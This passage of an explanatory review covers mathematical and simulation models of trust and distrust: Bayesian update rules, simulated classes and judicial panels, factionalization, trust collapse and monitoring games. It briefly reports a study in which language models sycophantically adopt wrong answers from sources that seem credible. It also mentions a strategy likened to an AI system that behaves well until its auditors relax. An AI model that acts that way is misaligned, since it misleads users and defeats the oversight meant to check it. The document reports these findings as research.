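opinion factor F_w = (1 − 2Φ(h_μ)) × g(h_w) ÷ Z

distrust factor F_μ = (1 − 2Φ(h_w)) × g(h_μ) ÷ Z

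where g is the height of the bell curve at that point. The listener's total moves towards the speaker's opinion by F_w × S ÷ √(1 + S), and μ rises by F_μ × V ÷ √(1 + V). The agent also updates both variances. Swapping the two fields swaps the two factors, so the rule treats doubt about oneself and doubt about the speaker in the same way.

Suppose a listener mildly disagrees with a speaker it trusts, so h_w is −0.5 and h_μ is −1. Before hearing the speaker, the listener gives the stated opinion a 31 per cent chance of being right and puts the chance of reversal at 16 per cent. Z is about 0.37, the opinion factor about 0.65 and the distrust factor about 0.25. If both variances are 1, hearing the speaker raises the opinion's chance of being right to 43 per cent and the chance of reversal to 20 per cent. The listener still disagrees, but less firmly, and trusts the speaker slightly less.

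The same strengths of opinion and distrust can combine in four ways:

| The listener... | h_w | h_μ | Z | Opinion factor | Distrust factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with a trusted speaker | 0.5 | −1 | 0.63 | 0.38 | −0.15 |
| disagrees with a trusted speaker | −0.5 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| agrees with a distrusted speaker | 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 | −0.65 | −0.25 |
| disagrees with a distrusted speaker | −0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.38 | 0.15 |

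A negative opinion factor means the listener moves away from the speaker's opinion. In the third row, a speaker the listener distrusts agrees with it, so the listener starts to doubt its own opinion. In the fourth row, a speaker it distrusts disagrees, which makes the listener surer of its opinion. Distrust always rises after disagreement and falls after agreement.

The philosopher Erik Olsson proposed a closely related rule, which Merdes and colleagues analyse. It represents the speaker's reliability with a Beta distribution and works with one statement at a time instead of a list of weights. Like Alves and Caticha's formulas, both of its formulas divide by the probability of hearing what the speaker said.

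### Why the less certain belief takes the blame

In the worked example, the listener's opinion changed more than its distrust because its own mistake was the more likely explanation for the surprise. The probability that the speaker was right and the channel left the answer unchanged was 0.26, more than twice the 0.11 probability that the speaker was wrong and the channel reversed the answer.

If the listener is much surer of its opinion, with h_w at −2, but trusts the speaker as before, the chance of a mistake by the listener is 0.02 and the chance of a reversal is 0.16, about eight times as high. The opinion factor falls to 0.21 and the distrust factor rises to 1.33, so the listener keeps its opinion and loses trust in the speaker. The change-over comes where h_w equals h_μ, because the two explanations are then equally likely.

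A person who is almost certain that a shop closes at six will doubt a stranger who says it closes at seven, but will probably doubt her own memory if a friend who works there says so. The variances help produce this difference. A large V pulls h_μ towards zero, which makes distrust the weaker belief, and it also makes each change in μ larger. An agent therefore revises its view of a newcomer faster than its view of an old acquaintance.

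V also separates a stranger from a speaker known to answer at random. Both can have a μ of 0, but V is large for the stranger and small for the random speaker. In either case the opinion factor is zero, so the listener learns nothing about the issue, but it can still learn about the speaker. One disagreement raises distrust of the stranger noticeably and of the random speaker barely at all. V does not always fall with experience, because a surprise can leave the listener less sure about the speaker when both explanations are plausible. In the worked example, V rises from 1 to 1.09.

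The rule loses some information. After a disagreement, "I was wrong" and "the speaker is unreliable" are rival explanations, so later evidence for one should count against the other. Suppose Irene disagrees with Ruth and trusts her less, then learns from the company's records that Ruth was right. Irene should reverse that loss of trust. Alves and Caticha's agents cannot do this because they store opinions and distrust in separate bell curves, with no record of the link between them. Alves and Caticha say that their modelling choices keep the two separate, but under their general formula a message creates a link, so the separation is an approximation.

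Merdes and colleagues find the same fault in Olsson's rule when agents apply it to one message at a time, which makes the final beliefs depend on the order of the messages. Agents could avoid this by remembering every message and recalculating from the beginning. Merdes and colleagues doubt that real people could do so, which makes the fault more acceptable in a model of people than in a method for finding the truth.

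### An expectation of being reliably wrong

In this model, distrusting a speaker means expecting the speaker to be reliably wrong, so an agent following this rule believes the opposite of what the speaker says. People, by contrast, usually stop listening to a colleague they distrust. A speaker leaves the agent's opinion unchanged only if the speaker's ε is one half.

This covers only part of what makes people distrust each other. Peter thinks Ruth would bend the budget figures, so he expects her to mislead him. But an agent would hold the same μ about a broken instrument, such as the gauge Merdes and colleagues mention, whose swapped labels make it read "hot" when it is cold. Its ε would be close to 1, yet nobody would say the gauge had betrayed them. Nadia thinks Ruth is simply bad with figures, which would put Ruth's ε nearer to one half, a value that counts as neither trust nor distrust.

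The listener also has nothing at stake, because it never hands over money or depends on the speaker for anything. The model therefore leaves out the willingness to be vulnerable, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman put at the centre of trust. The listener's distrust grows when it disagrees with the speaker, even if the speaker has never harmed it. An agent that is sure of its opinions will lose trust in an honest colleague who keeps disagreeing with it and gain trust in a swindler who always agrees.

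Believing the opposite works best when a question has only two answers. If Ruth lies about which of ten suppliers is cheapest, her answer rules out one supplier and leaves nine. It also works best when the speaker is equally unreliable on every subject. Peter expects Ruth to mislead him about her department's budget and perhaps about nothing else, but the agent stores one μ for everything she says. If she is honest about most things, the agent will trust her about the budget too.

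Alves and Caticha do not claim to have captured human trust. They use "mistrust as a portmanteau for several associated concepts" and say the nuances of those concepts are beyond them. In a second paper, *Homo Entropicus, the Emotional Agent and Societies of Neural Networks* (2021), they say that defining trust among humans is beyond their capabilities, and add only that they mean something close to distrust of an individual rather than of institutions. Their rule is best judged as an account of how a listener should treat a source that may be reversing its answers.

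### A class with one teacher

In the second paper, Alves and Caticha also tested the rule with a speaker who never changes. They simulated 300 students who learned from one teacher and did not talk to each other, before going on to panels of three judges and larger societies. At each step, a randomly chosen student heard the teacher's opinion on an issue from the syllabus and updated. The syllabus had one issue in one run and 300 in another.

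The students began with different knowledge of the subject and different levels of distrust, with the chance of reversal spread evenly between 0 and 1. Alves and Caticha graded them by how closely their weights matched the core of the subject. A perfect match scored 10 and the exact opposite scored 0, so a student who had learned nothing relevant would get about 5.

The class split into a group that trusted the teacher and had good grades and a group that distrusted the teacher and had bad grades. On average, students in both groups became more certain of their answers and of their view of the teacher. A capable student who strongly distrusted the teacher at the start could end up with a terrible grade, and a student who started out badly could do well if they had little distrust at the start. With 300 issues, the students' paths were less smooth, but the class still split into two groups.

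The split occurs because reversing the signs of both h_w and h_μ leaves Z unchanged. A student who is right and trusts the teacher therefore finds the lessons exactly as unsurprising as one who holds the opposite view and thinks the teacher is always wrong. Neither student can learn from the lessons which of them is right, and a student who starts between these two positions drifts towards one or the other. If knowledge and distrust conflict at the start, the less certain one tends to change to fit the other.

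Alves and Caticha suggest that the simulation could also represent people who come to deny something despite receiving correct information about it. It shows how this can happen to a listener who reasons carefully and has no wish to be deceived. But a simulated student with a grade near 0 has learned the subject in reverse, whereas most real students who distrust a teacher stop paying attention and learn little. The simulated students also have no textbook, exam results or classmates, any of which could break the symmetry by giving them some evidence about the right answers from another source.

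Olsson's rule has a similar problem. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) summarises earlier simulations in which isolated agents each received ten reports. Agents that revised their trust ended up with beliefs about as accurate as those of agents that kept it fixed, and slightly less accurate when the source was usually right. The rule can represent a source that is usually wrong, but revising trust did not protect agents from such a source either. A listener who begins by trusting it comes to believe what it says, and then takes its next report as evidence that it is reliable.

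Prior knowledge helped agents somewhat, and so did talking to others, at least at first. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents in which the evidence was right 66 per cent of the time. Agents that shared opinions and revised their trust initially found the truth fastest, but agents that shared opinions and kept their trust fixed later overtook them. In some runs, the agents that revised their trust settled into groups with opposite beliefs, and each group took the other's reports as evidence for its own belief.

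### Do people learn this way?

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested both directions of this relationship on people. In the first experiment, 99 participants rated how convincing some claims were from 0 to 10, then imagined a particular person making each claim and rated it again. For example, some participants imagined a specialist nurse saying that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, while others imagined a drug addict saying it. Reliable speakers raised the ratings by about 1.8 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by about 0.7. In a second sample of 79 people, the rise was 2.2 points and the fall was 1.7.

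Collins and colleagues take the falls as a sign that people treat some speakers' claims as evidence for the opposite, as Olsson's rule allows. However, participants first saw each claim with no speaker attached, and may have assumed that it came from somebody reasonably well informed. If so, learning that it came from an unreliable person would remove that support and lower the rating, even if they thought the person's word was no evidence either way. A drug addict who recommends valium also has an obvious motive, which the rule does not represent.

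Other participants rated the speaker's reliability before and after hearing the claim. Among 131 people, expected claims raised the rating by about 0.45 points and unexpected ones lowered it by about 1.1. The rise appeared again in a second sample of 79 people, but the fall was only 0.2 and could have been due to chance. People seem to gain trust in speakers who say what they expect. The evidence most needed for a model of distrust, that people lose trust in speakers who surprise them, is weaker.

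### Tests on a language model

Caticha and colleagues tested the two update factors on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI language model. In the opinion experiment, the model played an analyst who used invented historical records to answer questions such as which of two canal locks opened first. Each of six records supported one of the two answers, and the balance between them set the model's initial opinion. A second analyst then gave an answer. The prompt stated how many of the last 20 such questions this analyst had got right: 0, 4, 10, 16 or 20.

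Caticha and colleagues measured how far the second analyst's answer moved the language model by adding records on the other side until the model's conclusion changed. They did this once without the analyst's answer and once with it. If the change took two extra records without the answer and five with it, the answer had the same effect as three records. They combined eleven invented settings, five balances of records, five track records and two possible answers to get 550 measurements, which took 10,323 calls to the model.

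The measured change had the same sign as the opinion factor in 94.7 per cent of cases, and the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.90, where 1 would mean their order matched perfectly. This is good evidence that the language model can treat a speaker's answer as evidence against that answer. Two of the five track records belonged to analysts who were wrong at least 16 times out of 20, so a model that always moved towards the analyst's answer would have matched the predicted sign in at most about 60 per cent of cases. But the prompt supplied the track record, with answers "later established beyond doubt", so the language model had to use a known level of reliability rather than learn it from disagreement.

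In the trust experiment, Caticha and colleagues first asked the language model for its opinion on mild themes, such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education. They then gave the opinion back to the model and told it to hold the view either firmly or tentatively. Next, the model read two to five earlier statements by another agent, some agreeing with its view and some disagreeing, and estimated the chance that this agent's judgement was sound. It estimated the chance again after reading one more statement that strongly agreed or disagreed with its view. The researchers never told the model whether the other agent was reliable.

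The design combined 20 themes, two levels of conviction and nine histories into 360 situations. Four lacked suitable material. The other 356 were each paired with an agreeing and a disagreeing message, which gave 712 measurements from 3,916 calls. Distrust changed in the predicted direction in 86.0 per cent of cases, and the change had a correlation of 0.85 with the distrust factor.

The sign result is weaker evidence than it seems, because any rule in which agreement raises trust and disagreement lowers it would predict the same signs. The correlation is more informative, since it also depends on the size of the changes. But Caticha and colleagues compare the measurements only with their own formula, and a simpler rule might have fit them nearly as well.

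The answers are also ambiguous. Caticha et al. treat a 20 per cent chance of sound judgement as an 80 per cent chance that the agent reverses the truth, but someone who gives that answer about a colleague's views on education may mean only that the colleague is a poor guide.

Both experiments used one language model at its low reasoning setting. For each experiment, Caticha and colleagues fitted one scale to make the formula's changes match the size of the measured ones, so the tests do not support the absolute size of the changes. They do support the pattern, because the scale does not affect the signs or the correlations.

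*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) provides some independent support. They asked four language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt gave the claim's source a better record of past accuracy.

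The effect varied greatly between models. In a further comparison, which also included questions the models had first got wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted an answer suggested by a credible source 98 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 only 27 per cent. A scale fitted to one language model could therefore be badly wrong for another.

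## What agents do with distrust, and what follows for the society

Peter expects Ruth to distort the budget figures. He could give less weight to what she tells him, believe the opposite, avoid her, refuse to give her the budget, or give it to her and check her work. He distrusts her equally in each case, but what he does affects what he can learn. If she is honest, he will find out by checking her work but not by refusing to give her the budget.

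In a simulated society, many agents repeatedly choose what to do with their distrust, so two populations with the same level of distrust can end up in very different states. Most of the models that illustrate this also differ in other ways, such as what the agents know and what they have at stake, so comparisons between them are rough. A model of agents who share evidence comes closest to a controlled comparison.

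### Giving less weight to what others say

Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, simulated a community trying to find out which of two actions works better, such as doctors choosing between two pills. The doctors all know that the first pill works half the time. The second works slightly more often, but they don't know whether it is better or worse. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the second pill is better. In each round, those who favour it prescribe it to several patients and report the results to everyone. The others prescribe the first pill and learn nothing from it.

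If the doctors trust every report, they always end up agreeing. They may agree on the wrong answer, because once nobody prescribes the second pill there is no new evidence in its favour. Weatherall and O'Connor added distrust by making each doctor doubt a report more when it comes from someone whose beliefs are further from her own:

credence in the report = 1 − m × distance × (1 − prior probability of the result)

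The distance is the gap between the two doctors' beliefs, m is the strength of distrust, and the prior probability is how likely the listener thought the result was before she heard about it. Her credence in the result cannot fall below 0. She then averages what she would believe if the result had occurred and if it had not, weighted by that credence. The doctors work out their distrust afresh from the distance each time, rather than storing a distrust variable for each colleague.

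Suppose m is 2 and a doctor's credence in a result is 0.75 before a colleague reports it. If the colleague's belief differs from hers by 0.2, the report raises her credence to 0.90. At a distance of 0.5, her credence stays at 0.75. At 0.8 it falls to 0.60, and her belief moves in the opposite direction from the one the result supports. Weatherall and O'Connor call this "anti-updating", and it occurs whenever m times the distance exceeds 1. They also ran a version in which doctors ignore reports from colleagues beyond that point.

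In the main simulations, the agents had two unrelated questions to answer and measured their distance from one another using both beliefs together. They usually agreed on the truth when distrust was weak, but almost always split on both questions when it was strong. Their answers to the two questions were also more strongly correlated than when they judged each question separately, because they had listened to the same agents about both. Factions therefore formed around unrelated beliefs, although the agents had no ideology or party to connect those beliefs.

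Weatherall and O'Connor also started some runs with half the agents certain of one answer to the first question and half certain of the other. The two halves tended to end up on opposite sides of the second question too. The correlation between beliefs on the two questions weakened when m rose above 1, but only because the population then split into four groups, one for each combination of beliefs.

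In these runs, a split on the second question was more likely when doctors anti-updated than when they ignored distant reports. In the mistaken camp, doctors who ignored the other side kept varying, low levels of confidence in the second pill, while those who anti-updated became almost certain that it was worse. Factions formed in both cases, so polarisation does not require anti-updating.

Stronger distrust generally left fewer agents with true beliefs, because the doctors who doubted the second pill discounted evidence from the only people testing it. In split populations, the share with the false belief approached one half as distrust grew. Very low levels of distrust were a small exception, where slower learning seems to have kept the agents from settling on a wrong answer too early.

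This counts less against distrust than it seems to, because every agent in the model reports its evidence honestly, so there are no misleading reports to guard against. A reader of *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"*, a blog post about the model, suggested that discounting might do better than full trust if agents slanted their reports towards what they already believed. Weatherall and O'Connor express a similar reservation, and they present the model as showing how factions could arise, not how existing ones did.

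How agents compare opinions also affects their tendency to disagree. In *Ideologically Motivated Biases in a Multiple Issues Opinion Model* (Maciel and Martins, 2019), agents move part of the way towards a speaker's opinion, and move less when they trust the speaker less. In the basic version, trust depends on how far apart the two are on the issue under discussion. In one variant, the listener compares the average of its own opinions on all issues with the speaker's average. In another, it compares its own average with the one opinion it has just heard. Both variants weakened the tendency to disagree.

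Weatherall and O'Connor instead found more polarisation when agents judged each other on several issues. The two results are compatible because the models combine issues differently. Suppose one agent's opinions on two issues are 0.9 and 0.1, and another's are 0.1 and 0.9. Weatherall and O'Connor's distance between them is 1.13, out of a maximum of 1.41. Their averages are both 0.5, so in Maciel and Martins's first variant they have no reason to distrust each other. Judging people by their views as a whole can therefore increase or reduce distrust, depending on whether disagreements add up or cancel out.

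### Learning the opposite or losing touch

Reversal is occasional in Weatherall and O'Connor's model, but it is central to the update rule described earlier, in which a listener treats a distrusted speaker's claims as evidence against those claims. Alves and Caticha contrast this with breaking off contact, using two terms from biology. Populations are allopatric if a barrier such as a mountain range separates them, and sympatric if they share a territory. In allopatric group formation, agents that repeatedly disagree stop interacting, whereas in sympatric group formation they keep talking and each learns the opposite of what the other says.

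In a simulation, allopatric distrust makes a listener less likely to hear a distrusted speaker, while sympatric distrust changes what the listener does with the message. Caticha and colleagues choose the speaker and listener at random at every step, so distrust never reduces contact in their model.

A population can divide into two camps when agents lose contact with those they distrust, or when they keep listening but learn the opposite of what they hear. The camps should respond differently to a new issue in the two cases. Suppose somebody proposes a new bridge in a divided town. If the camps have lost contact, neither knows what the other thinks, and both may come to support the bridge. If they still talk and learn the opposite, support in one camp gives the other a reason to oppose it. Bringing the camps together might help in the first case, but in the second it would give people more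 messages to reverse.

Alves and Caticha used the sympatric version to ask whether dislike between people causes their disagreement or results from it. When their agents discussed few issues, camps of mutual trust formed first. The agents then learned from those they trusted and learned the reverse from those they distrusted, so their opinions separated too. When there were many issues, opinions separated first and the camps of trust formed afterwards.

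That answer depends on the agents' learning rule and on reading distrust as dislike. When Alves and Caticha gave the agents a simpler rule, with a single overall number for their uncertainty about the issues, trust always separated first. Distrust in the model is an estimate of how often a speaker reverses the truth, and people can be fond of a friend whose opinions are usually wrong.

### Cutting ties

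When people end a relationship, they can lose more than a source of opinions. da Gama Batista, Bouchaud and Challet (2014), in *Sudden Trust Collapse in Networked Societies*, wanted to explain the financial crisis of 2008, when banks stopped lending to each other although no war or natural disaster had destroyed anything. The agents in their model can be people, firms or banks. Each has a single trustworthiness value, which may be negative and which all the others see, so an agent cannot be trusted by one partner and distrusted by another. The value has three parts:

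trustworthiness = intrinsic value + support from partners − d × latest fall in trustworthiness

Support grows with the number of partners and their trustworthiness, up to a limit, and becomes negative if the partners are untrustworthy on average. The panic factor, d, makes a fall in trustworthiness cause a further fall, but there is no equivalent factor for rises.

At each step the program picks pairs of agents and may create or cut a link between them. This depends on a quantity z:

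z = e^(α × average trustworthiness in the society − β × difference between the two agents)

chance of cutting an existing link = 1 ÷ (1 + z)

α is the effect of general confidence, and β is the effect of the agents' preference for partners about as trustworthy as themselves. If α is 1 and the two agents are equally trustworthy, the chance of cutting a link is 12 per cent when average trustworthiness is 2 and 88 per cent when it is −2. New links become more likely as z rises. Links raise trustworthiness, which makes links less likely to be cut, so a rise or fall in either can reinforce itself.

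The society tends to settle into one of two states, a dense network with high trust or a sparse one with low trust. For a wide range of settings, either state can last, and the starting point determines which one occurs. In a run with 100 agents and a high panic factor, the network switched between the two without an outside shock. Trust built up steadily but collapsed abruptly when a few chance breaks set off a cascade.

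Such spontaneous collapses are extremely rare in large networks, but a fall in the agents' intrinsic trustworthiness can still cause a collapse. When da Gama Batista and colleagues gradually lowered the average intrinsic trustworthiness, on a scale adjusted for network size, the dense network collapsed at about −1. When they raised the average again, the network did not recover until it reached about 0. Between those points, two societies whose members are equally trustworthy on average could have very different levels of trust.

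The model also has a third state, a "wary" society in which agents distrust each other on average but keep enough links to hold most of the network together. It requires that agents meet often and that distrust does not discourage links too much. For a large network whose average intrinsic value is zero, da Gama Batista and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the number of partners each agent has:

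partners × e^(φ × partners) = r

The meeting rate, r, is the number of partners an agent would have if trust had no effect on links. The parameter φ combines the effect of general confidence with the amount of trustworthiness that partners pass on. If r is 20, agents have about 8.5 partners when φ is 0.1 and 2.2 when φ is 1. When φ is 3, they have about one, and the network breaks into fragments.

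The wary state also appears in simulations, so it is not just a product of the approximation. It gives a reason not to measure trust by counting relationships, since people may keep dealing with those they distrust because they keep running into them. But Da Gama Batista and colleagues call the model highly stylised and leave open how to fit it to bank loans or survey answers. Its trustworthiness value is also closer to a credit rating than to one agent's opinion of another.

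### Refusing to deal with strangers

Klein and Marx (2018), in *Generalized Trust in the Mirror*, modelled people who must decide whether to deal with someone they know nothing about. Their 1,500 agents wander a grid and meet whoever is next to them. In each meeting, one agent, the trustor, can hand something of value to the other, the trustee. A trustworthy trustee makes the exchange profitable for both, while an untrustworthy one keeps the gains and leaves the trustor worse off. Each agent is either always trustworthy or always untrustworthy as a trustee.

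An agent stores one number for everybody, its estimate of how likely a stranger is to be trustworthy. It deals if the number is at least 0.5 and refuses otherwise. After each meeting it updates:

new expectation = (1 − s) × old expectation + s × evidence

The evidence is 1 or 0, and s, the weight of new evidence, is between 0.03 and 0.1. A trustor who deals learns whether the trustee was honest. A trustee learns whether the trustor was willing to deal, and treats this as a hint about how trustworthy people are in general. If s is 0.05 and a trustee cheats an agent whose expectation is 0.52, that expectation falls to 0.494. The agent then refuses the next stranger, and can no longer discover from its own dealings that most people are honest.

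Klein and Marx ran 46,080 simulations in which 40 to 70 per cent of agents were trustworthy. In the long run, either almost everyone was willing to deal or almost everyone refused. The agents' average expectation at the start influenced the outcome more than the share who were actually trustworthy.

This can happen because the update rule makes an agent's expectation depend partly on whether others trust it, as well as on whether they are trustworthy. In a society where everyone deals, an agent always gets good news as a trustee, but as a trustor it gets good news only from honest partners. If 40 per cent of people are trustworthy and the agent plays both roles equally often, its expectation will hover around 0.7, well above the threshold, although most people would cheat it. In a society where everyone refuses, the only news is other people's refusals, so expectations sink towards 0 even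 if 70 per cent are trustworthy.

Distrust is also more stable than trust. Agents who deal still meet cheats, so their expectations never settle at 1, while the expectations of agents who refuse to deal can approach 0. Agents who deal also receive evidence in both roles and update about twice as often, so they have more chances to change their minds. When agents moved only one step per round, they formed clusters, and the distrusting clusters tended to spread into the trusting ones. Fewer of these runs ended in general trust than did runs with more movement. Some theorists of social capital expect the reverse, because they think settled communities support trust.

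The result depends on agents giving a neighbour's refusal as much weight as an actual case of cheating. People might reasonably give it less, since the neighbour may only be copying others. The threshold also hides the difference between an agent at 0.45, which lacks enough trust to deal, and an agent at 0.02, which expects to lose its money. Both refuse, and their refusals have the same effect on everyone they meet.

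### Checking up on the other

When agents refuse to interact with those they distrust, trust and cooperation are hard to separate, because an agent that does not trust cannot take part. Many game-theoretic models go further and count cooperation itself as trust. Under that definition, populations with more trust cooperate more by definition, and no simulation could show otherwise. Testing whether trust increases cooperation requires a measure of trust that could rise while cooperation stays the same.

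*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to earlier models, including those based on the trust game, which measure trust by how much money a person sends. It defines trust as reduced monitoring. For example, a buyer who doesn't trust a seller may still place orders but will inspect every delivery, and will stop doing so once they trust the seller.

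Their agents play a game with the same partner for 50 rounds on average, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate or defect. Finding out what the partner did costs a monitoring fee. There are five strategies:

- Always cooperate, and never check.
- Always defect, and never check.
- Tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move, which means checking every round.
- Trust-based cooperation: play tit-for-tat until the partner has built up a lead of cooperative moves over defections, then cooperate and check only occasionally. After catching a defection, return to tit-for-tat for good.
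- Trust-based defection: cooperate until the partner should have stopped checking regularly, then defect.

In the main runs, the required lead was three, and once that lead was reached the chance of checking in each round was 25 per cent. If each check costs 0.25, then over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, tit-for-tat spends 12.5 on checking, while trust-based cooperation makes about 15 checks and spends 3.7. But a partner who switches to defection after gaining trust can exploit trust-based cooperation for about four rounds on average before a check reveals the switch. Perret and colleagues compare this partner's strategy to an AI system that behaves well until its auditors relax.

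A population of 100 agents then evolved, as agents tended to copy strategies that earned more. Perret and colleagues compared cooperation rates with and without the two trust-based strategies in three types of game. In all three, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. The games differ in T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector.

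| Game | Payoffs | Best move in a single round | Effect of trust on cooperation without mistakes | Effect when agents sometimes make mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T above 1, S below 0 | Defect, whatever the partner does | Increase at every monitoring cost tested | Increase, largest when 2–3 per cent of moves are mistakes |
| Snowdrift | T above 1, S between 0 and 1 | The opposite of the partner's move | Limited | Increase |
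| Stag Hunt | T between 0 and 1, S below 0 | The same as the partner's move | Little or none | Increase |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust-based cooperation was the most successful strategy at intermediate monitoring costs. Tit-for-tat became too expensive, and agents who always cooperated hardly survived. When monitoring was very expensive, constant defection became the most common strategy, but cooperation was still more frequent than without the trust-based strategies.

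The Stag Hunt result shows why it is useful to measure trust separately from cooperation. Trust-based cooperation was common there too, but it did not raise the level of cooperation, a result that a model equating the two could not have produced. Agents who check their partners help cooperation get started, but once it is established, those who always cooperate do just as well without giving up any payoff to check.

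If an agent defects by mistake, a partner using tit-for-tat defects in return, and two such agents can retaliate against each other for many rounds. An agent that checks its partner's moves only occasionally will overlook most of the partner's mistakes. Mistakes made trust-based cooperation less common, and constant defection gained the most, but trust-based cooperation remained frequent even when 5 per cent of moves were mistakes.

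Perret and colleagues also made agents more trusting by cutting the chance of checking from 25 to 4 per cent, which raised cooperation in the Snowdrift and Stag Hunt games but lowered it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At the lower rate, a partner who starts defecting in a 50-round game can exploit a trusting agent for about 21 rounds instead of four. Perret and colleagues chose the checking rates themselves, so the simulations do not show what rate would evolve. Their agents also cannot regain trust once they have lost it.

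Like refusal, monitoring does not show whether an agent distrusts its partner or merely lacks trust in it. An agent using trust-based cooperation checks both a new partner and one that has betrayed it every round, though only the new partner can still earn its trust.

Perret and colleagues suggest measuring trust in people by how often they decline to pay to check on a partner. They cite a repeated trust game experiment in which investors checked less when checking cost money, and less in later rounds, much as the strategy in their model would. But people may skip a check because they trust their partner, because it costs too much, or because they have already decided what to do. In the model, agents who always defect never check anyone, so an experimenter who counted only skipped checks would record them as the most trusting players.

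## Giving each member of a group a level of distrust: starting values and group labels

The program must give an agent's distrust of another agent a value before the agent can act on it. If every agent keeps a value for every other agent, a society of N agents needs N × (N − 1) values, because Peter's distrust of Ruth and Ruth's distrust of Peter are separate numbers. Three agents need 6 values, 100 agents need 9,900, and a town of 10,000 people would need almost 100 million. If agents also store how unsure they are of each value, the society needs twice as many numbers.

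A modeller must set the starting levels of distrust before most pairs of agents have met, so these values cannot come from the agents' own experience. The modeller can give every pair the same value, draw the values at random, or infer them from something known about the agents, such as their political party.

### Equal and random starting values

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026), each of 20 agents stored a trust value from 0 to 1 for each of the other 19, and all 380 values started at 0.5. No group was favoured at the start, so any lasting difference between groups must have developed during the run.

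However, a midpoint is not neutral if the program compares it with a threshold. In Lee's simulation, an alliance succeeds only if the target's trust is above 0.55. An agent that starts at 0.5 therefore rejects the first offer it receives, unless its trust has already risen. One earlier compliment, which adds 0.15, would be enough. If the values had started at 0.6, every agent would have accepted. The runs were also short, with one agent acting towards one other in each of 500 turns. Each of the 190 pairs interacted fewer than three times on average, so the invented 0.5 still makes up much of the final value.

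Caticha and colleagues drew each agent's starting distrust μ at random, uniformly between −1 and +1, and set the variance to 1. An agent's first estimate of the chance that another agent reverses the truth therefore lies between 24 and 76 per cent. This makes the agents differ, but about half of the relationships begin with some distrust that has no cause. The draws are also independent, whereas in a real office two people who distrust the same colleague have quite possibly talked to each other.

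These arbitrary values can have lasting effects. In the simulated class with one teacher, the initial draw helped determine whether a student learned the subject or its reverse. A modeller who draws values at random therefore has to repeat the run many times and look for patterns that recur, and can say little about any particular agent.

### Working backwards from judges' votes

Modellers can choose values with less guesswork by basing them on group membership, if data exist to check them against. US federal courts of appeals usually decide cases in panels of three judges, each appointed by a Republican or a Democratic president. Cass Sunstein and colleagues collected these judges' votes for their book *Are Judges Political?* (2006). Republican and Democratic appointees voted differently, judges outnumbered by the other party's appointees voted more like them, and judges who sat only with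 their own party's appointees voted more ideologically.

Alves and Caticha looked for a level of trust between simulated judges that would produce the same pattern. Each judge's starting opinions combined, in equal parts, a view of the law shared by all judges, a party line, and a random personal element. The judges on a panel then exchanged opinions about a case and updated their opinions and distrust by the rule described earlier.

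A panel of three needs only six distrust values. Judges of the same party always began with firm trust in each other (μ = −1, V = 0.1). For judges of different parties, Alves and Caticha tried four settings:

| Scenario | Distrust μ | Variance V | Initial chance that the other party's judge reverses the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous and certain | −1 | 0.1 | 17% |
| Courteous and uncertain | −1 | 5 | 34% |
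| Discourteous and uncertain | +1 | 5 | 66% |
| Discourteous and certain | +1 | 0.1 | 83% |

To compare the simulation with the courts, they sorted votes into six categories, according to which of two parties the judge belonged to and whether the judge sat with zero, one or two colleagues from the other party. For each category, they listed how far the share of liberal votes was above or below 50 per cent in each of 15 areas of law, such as affirmative action and campaign finance. They treated each list as a vector and measured the angles between the vectors.

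With only two areas, judges who voted liberal 70 per cent of the time in one and 60 per cent in the other would have the list (20, 10). The list (−20, −10) would point the opposite way, at an angle of 180 degrees to the first. Alves and Caticha also calculated these angles for the simulated judges, using 15 artificial cases and a few hundred sets of starting conditions.

Only the courteous and certain scenario came close to the real angles. It even reproduced the odd finding that a Republican sitting with two Democrats votes more liberally than a Democrat sitting with two Republicans.

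The update rule explains why courtesy alone was not enough. An outnumbered judge moves towards the opinions of colleagues it trusts, but a little disagreement can turn uncertain trust into distrust. Suppose a judge mildly disagrees with a colleague from the other party, with an agreement field of −0.5. If the judge is courteous and certain, its estimate of the chance of reversal rises from 17 to 18 per cent. If it is courteous but uncertain, the estimate rises from 34 to 44 per cent, and a second disagreement over the same case raises it to just over 50 per cent, the threshold at which trust becomes distrust.

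Alves and Caticha conclude that the model behaves like the real courts only if judges trust colleagues from the other party and are quite sure of that trust. But they chose the starting distrust to fit the votes and had no direct evidence of what judges think of each other. They also gave law, party and personality equal weight in all four scenarios. They acknowledge that other weights could improve the fit, but other weights might also change which scenario fits best. Judges who share more of their view of the law start closer together, so they would vote more alike even with less trust between the parties. Alves and Caticha tried leaving out the law or the party line, and neither version resembled the courts, but these tests don't rule out a court with less trust between the parties and a stronger common view of the law.

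Their measure of fit also leaves out how strongly judges lean. The lists (20, 10) and (10, 5) point in the same direction, so the angle between them is zero, even though the first group leans twice as far from an even split as the second. The angles would not show it if sitting with the other party halved a judge's lean in every area.

Judges may also go along with colleagues for reasons other than trust, such as avoiding the work of writing a dissent. Verma, Parthasarathy and Chen (2017), in *The Genealogy of Ideology*, found that the number of times two judges sit together plays a role in dissent, but the simulated judges have no history with each other. Cohen, in *The Pervasive Influence of Ideology at the Federal Circuit Courts*, combined about 670,000 cases from 1985 to 2020 and found that judges' party affiliation helps to predict outcomes in all kinds of cases, including those that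 are not ideologically contested. A dataset of that size could make estimates of voting patterns more precise, but votes alone cannot show whether judges agree out of trust or for other reasons.

### A label that changes what agents hear

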